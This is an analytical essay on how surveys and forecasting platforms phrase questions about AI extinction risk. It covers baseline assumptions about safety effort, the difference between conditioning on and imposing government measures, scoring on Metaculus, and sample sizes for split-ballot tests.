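Suppose a survey had told some researchers in May 2026 and others in October to assume that "current effort" continues. In May, current effort would have included Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panellists who expected early government restrictions took this decision as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough to justify them. By mid-June, a later model, Mythos 5, was out, and the US government had suspended foreign nationals' access to it.

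The same panellists pointed to Article 93 of the EU's AI Act as the earliest plausible route to a restriction. The article's powers were due to take effect in August, so they would have counted as current effort in October but not in May. In September, Amodei called for slower development and for outside parties to help evaluate models. Some October respondents would probably have counted the industry's new willingness to slow down, even though his call was not itself a safeguard.

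Naming a date prevents this drift but doesn't settle which laws and practices count. The words "in force" exclude a law that a governor has signed but that hasn't taken effect. They fit voluntary decisions less well, because Anthropic, for example, could stop withholding a model at any time. The simplest rule is to assume that companies keep doing what they were doing on the named date. Under that rule, respondents would assume that Anthropic keeps withholding models like Mythos if the freeze were in May, but not if it were in mid-June. The organisers could publish a one-page list of the laws and practices they mean. Hardly anyone would read it during a 15-minute survey, but people who later argued about the result could check what respondents were asked to assume.

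An annual survey also needs a rule for whether to update the date. If it keeps 1 October 2026, respondents in 2030 will have to answer as if four years of new laws didn't exist. If it updates the date each time, the baseline changes between rounds. One round could use both dates, each for a random half of respondents, to measure how much the update alone changes the answers. Statisticians do something similar when they replace the basket of goods in a price index.

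Some forecasters already state conditions for their forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes its 2026 timelines conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. This condition rules out a deliberate slowdown, which is one form of safety effort, but doesn't specify how much safety research happens. Marcus Williams's 70% estimate, as reported in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, has a broader condition that also rules out regulation.

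The AI Futures timelines are about when advanced AI will arrive, not whether it will cause a disaster, but readers have to adjust them in the same way. If a forecast gives a 50% chance of some milestone by a certain year assuming no slowdown, and a reader sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay the milestone beyond that year, her overall chance of the milestone by then is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. This calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether or not progress would otherwise have been fast. Quoting the date without the no-slowdown condition makes the forecasters sound more certain of an early arrival than they are, unless they think a slowdown is impossible.

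### Asking respondents what they assumed

AI Impacts could keep its plain question, and with it the comparison with earlier years, and add a follow-up:

> When you answered the last question, which of these came closest to what you assumed about efforts to reduce the risks from AI? (a) They stop. (b) They stay at today's level. (c) They keep growing as they have been. (d) I allowed for the different things people might do and how likely each is. (e) Nobody outside the AI companies intervenes. (f) I didn't think about it.

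Adding a follow-up to the extinction question would have little downside. According to AI Impacts, that question comes at the end of the survey, so a follow-up would hardly influence other answers. On average, 96% of the people who see a question answer it, and a random subset of respondents already gets open-ended follow-ups to some questions.

The main weakness is that people may not remember assuming anything, and may choose option (d) because it sounds like what a careful person would have done. An open question, such as "What did you assume governments and companies would do?", would avoid suggesting an answer. Somebody would have to sort the replies, but a few hundred would probably be enough.

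Written comments have exposed this kind of problem before, in a case where the ratings alone would have looked like ordinary opinions. The Delphi study included harm to AI systems among its 24 risks, but its severity scale had no category for it, so experts were told to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Saeri and colleagues found from the comments that experts struggled to do this, and several explained that their ratings reflected doubts about the framing rather than a judgement of how much the risk matters.

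Neither kind of follow-up repairs the original answer. If someone says she assumed today's level of effort, the organisers still don't know what her unconditional estimate would have been. They could ask her for it, or collect its parts:

> How likely is it that effort to reduce the risks from AI will be much less than today, about the same as today, or much more than today? The three probabilities should add up to 100%. For each level, how likely is human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if effort turns out to be at that level?

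Suppose a respondent answered 10% to the plain question. She then gives the three levels chances of 20%, 50% and 30%, and puts the risk at 40%, 10% and 5%. By the law of total probability, her unconditional estimate should be

0.2 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% = 14.5%

A respondent may well have answered the plain question for the middle level of safety effort only. The survey software could show her both figures and let her change whichever seems wrong.

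This wording requires six more numbers from people who already find probabilities difficult. In the 2023 survey, 196 respondents gave answers in which the chance of reaching a milestone fell as the date moved later, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues removed those answers afterwards. A check during the survey would let respondents correct such mistakes. Listing three levels may also lead people to give each about a third, so the organisers should test the question with a different number of levels before relying on it.

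### When strong measures are a bad sign

A respondent who learns that governments have adopted strong measures has a reason to lower her estimate of the risk, because people are trying hard to reduce it. But she may raise her estimate overall, because something has probably frightened them.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 futures, AI does something alarming in 2,000 and nothing alarming in the other 8,000. Governments adopt strong measures in 90% of the alarming futures and 10% of the others. Strong measures halve the risk, from 40% to 20% in the alarming futures and from 4% to 2% in the others.

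| | Strong measures | Weak measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming futures | 1,800 futures, 360 disasters | 200 futures, 80 disasters |
| Calm futures | 800 futures, 16 disasters | 7,200 futures, 288 disasters |
| All futures | 2,600 futures, 376 disasters | 7,400 futures, 368 disasters |
| Risk | 14.5% | 5.0% |

Strong measures halve the risk wherever governments adopt them. The risk is still almost three times as high in futures with strong measures as in futures without them, because governments mostly adopt such measures in alarming futures.

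A government considering the measures needs a different comparison. If it imposed them in all 10,000 futures, there would be 400 disasters in the alarming futures and 160 in the calm ones, a risk of 5.6%. If it never imposed them, there would be 800 and 320, a risk of 11.2%.

Statisticians distinguish the two quantities by writing do(S) when somebody imposes S, here the strong measures. With D for disaster and w for the kind of future, alarming or calm,

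P(D|S) = Σ_w P(w|S) × P(D|w, S)

P(D|do(S)) = Σ_w P(w) × P(D|w, S)

The formulas differ only in their weights. In the example, conditioning on strong measures raises the probability of alarming futures from 20% to 69%, while imposing the measures leaves it at 20%. The second formula gives the right answer only if w covers everything that affects both the danger and the chance that governments act, and nobody could list all of it.

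The conditional questions that Sarma and colleagues recommend could therefore mislead a government. If it took the answers literally, it would see a risk estimate of 14.5% with strong measures and 5.0% without them, and would conclude that the measures are harmful.

Published forecasts may already contain the same confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Rapid progress might weaken democracies, but it may also be more likely if governments have already stopped listening to objections. In that case, part of the 25% would reflect how those governments already behave rather than AI's effects.

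The strong-measures version above has this problem, because a respondent may wonder why every country agreed to such strict rules. A further sentence would turn it into a question about an intervention:

> Assume that governments adopted these measures for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is, so their decision is not evidence about the danger. Do take into account any effects the measures themselves would have.

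The last part matters because licensing might lead some developers to work in secret, and respondents should count that as an effect of the package. An early starting date also helps, since it leaves less time for something alarming to happen before the measures begin.

The frozen version needs an equivalent sentence for the opposite reason. If a respondent is told that nobody adds any safeguards for decades, she may infer that nobody ever saw a reason to. In the example, she would then answer 5.0%, although the risk if no more safeguards are added is 11.2%. The organisers could add: "Assume that this remains true even if AI proves much more dangerous than people now expect."

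These additions make the questions stranger. Some respondents will find it hard to believe that governments would see a disaster coming and do nothing, or would regulate AI strictly for reasons unrelated to its dangers. AI Impacts could use its think-aloud tests to find out how people handle this, by asking each person to explain why governments acted as they did in the future she imagined.

The consistency check also doesn't work with intervention wordings, because the law of total probability requires conditional estimates. In the example, weighting the intervention figures by how often governments adopt each policy gives 0.26 × 5.6% + 0.74 × 11.2%, or 9.7%, but the true overall risk is 7.4%. A respondent with consistent beliefs would therefore appear to have made a mistake.

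### Conditional questions that somebody has to score

Metaculus annuls the half of a conditional pair whose condition fails, so it would score the strong-measures half only in futures where governments adopt strong measures. In the example, most of those futures are alarming, so a forecaster who wants a good score should answer 14.5%. If she reports the 5.6% that a government needs, she should expect to lose points. There is also a 74% chance that Metaculus will annul this half, which gives her less reason to work hard on it.

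Metaculus couldn't solve this by adding the condition that governments act "for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is". Moderators would have to judge the motives of every legislature involved, and a strict moderator would annul almost every such question.

The site could instead include the warning signs in the condition. Forecasters could give two estimates of the risk if governments adopt the measures before 2028: one assuming that no AI incident has killed more than 50 people by then, and one assuming that such an incident has happened. Anyone could combine the two answers using the chance of an incident, as in the second formula. The first condition would be true in only 8% of the futures in the example, so Metaculus would annul that question 92% of the time. This wording would also miss subtler reasons for alarm, such as a classified report that legislators have read but forecasters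 haven't.

Random selection can remove the problem entirely. If a foundation draws lots among equally good safety projects, the result of the draw is not evidence of how dangerous AI is. A forecast of what will happen if a project is funded is then the same as a forecast of what funding it would cause. No single project is likely to have a measurable effect on the risk of extinction, so forecasters would have to predict a more immediate outcome, such as whether the next generation of models passes a test for deception. This method can't be used for a worldwide ban, because no government will decide on one by lottery, but a government might choose at random which companies to inspect first. Forecasters could then predict how the inspected companies will compare with the others.

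### A split-ballot test

AI Impacts already assigns respondents at random to different wordings of its extinction question, so it could test baselines without recruiting more people. One group would answer the plain question, and the other groups would answer the all-things-considered, frozen and strong-measures versions. The last two versions would include the intervention sentences. The trend version could be left out because it is too vague.

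The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the smallest difference in means worth detecting. The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 come from the normal distribution. They correspond to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ when there is one. With Kauk's standard deviation of 23 points for the general question and a difference of 5 points,

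n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23² / 5² ≈ 332

The sample grows quickly as the difference shrinks.

| Difference in means to detect | People per wording | People for four wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 83 | 332 |
| 5 points | 332 | 1,328 |
| 3 points | 923 | 3,692 |
| 2 points | 2,076 | 8,304 |

Portfolio reports that 1,489 people answered one of the three extinction questions in the 2024 survey, which is enough to test four wordings and detect a difference of 5 points. With the 2,637 answers from 2023, AI Impacts could have detected a difference of about 3.5 points.

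A 5-point threshold is reasonable for strong measures. In the Delphi study, pragmatic mitigations cut most of the leading estimates by 40% or more, and a 40% cut would lower the general question's mean of 16.2% by 6.5 points. But the gap between the plain and the all-things-considered versions could easily be 2 points or less, and no ESPAI round has been large enough to reliably detect a gap that small.

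With small groups, a difference between two questions is harder to distinguish from chance. In the 2022 round, the control question's mean was 4.8 points above the general question's, but Grace and colleagues had only 162 and 149 answers. The standard error of the difference was about 2.7 points, so the gap could have been chance. The gap in 2023 was smaller, at 3.2 points, but much less likely to be chance because the groups were several times larger.

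The groups might need to be larger for two reasons. Answers to the control question had a standard deviation of 26 points, and if answers to a new version varied as much, each group would need about 425 people. Comparing the plain question with three others also raises the chance of a false positive. A common correction divides the 5% significance threshold by three, which raises the requirement to about 443 people per wording, or 1,772 in all. AI Impacts, which registered its analysis plan before the 2023 survey, could avoid the correction by naming one main comparison in advance.

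If the plain question got about the same answers as the all-things-considered version, and the frozen version got clearly higher ones, most respondents were probably giving unconditional estimates. If the plain question's answers instead matched the frozen version's, most respondents were probably assuming that safety effort stays at its current level. A mean halfway between the two would be harder to interpret, because respondents might be evenly split between the two readings, or they might all be assuming a moderate increase in effort. The follow-up question about assumptions could help distinguish these cases.

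Finding that the answers were "much the same" would also not rule out a real difference. With 372 people per group, a quarter of the 2024 answers, the margin of error on a difference between groups would be about 3.3 points either way. Even if two groups had identical means, the real difference could be 3 points, about a fifth of the average estimate.

#### Skewed answers and round numbers

The formula works reasonably well even though the answers are heavily skewed, because the means of groups this large are roughly normally distributed. But a few people can still move a mean. If five of 332 respondents answered 100% instead of 5%, the group's mean would rise by 1.4 percentage points.

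Extreme answers have little effect on medians, but medians are a poor alternative here because they stay at one round number and then jump to another. The share of respondents who answer at least 10% is easier to interpret, but with 332 people per group, it would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be detectable with the same reliability. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which excludes a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest answers, for one comparison of dates. This would reduce the influence of extreme answers on the extinction questions too, but it would also discard the answers of the most worried people, whose estimates might change the most when the baseline does. AI Impacts could report the ordinary means as the main result and the trimmed means as a check, as long as it made that choice before seeing the data.

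Rounding hides small changes. A respondent whose estimate falls from 5% to 4% when she reads about strong measures may type 5% anyway, and one who answers 0% on the plain question can't go lower. Kauk told language models to "Use as many decimal places as you need", and a survey could give people the same instruction. If it does, every group should get the instruction, because a new answer format can change estimates far more than a new baseline would. The organisers should also keep inequalities as respondents typed them. In 2023, Grace and colleagues converted answers such as "<20" to 20, so an answer of "<1" was presumably recorded as 1.

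#### Adding a second question for each person

Respondents could answer one version chosen at random, then a second version. Their first answers would allow a comparison between groups who had seen only one version, and comparing each person's two answers would show how their estimate changes with the assumption about safety effort. The within-person comparison needs far fewer respondents because differences between worried and unworried people cancel out. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.8, about 66 people are enough to detect a 5-point change. This comparison may exaggerate the change, since respondents can see which assumption differs, but comparing it with the difference between groups in the first answers would show by how much.

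The survey could end by asking respondents what the question had told them to assume. In their Harvard poll, Kestin and Soares added a bracketed instruction after the question, where a hurried reader could skip it, and the poll included no check for this. Putting the assumption first should help. If many respondents still get the last item wrong, a small difference in answers between wordings may mean only that they didn't read the wording. The main analysis should still include these respondents, because without them the groups being compared would no longer be random.
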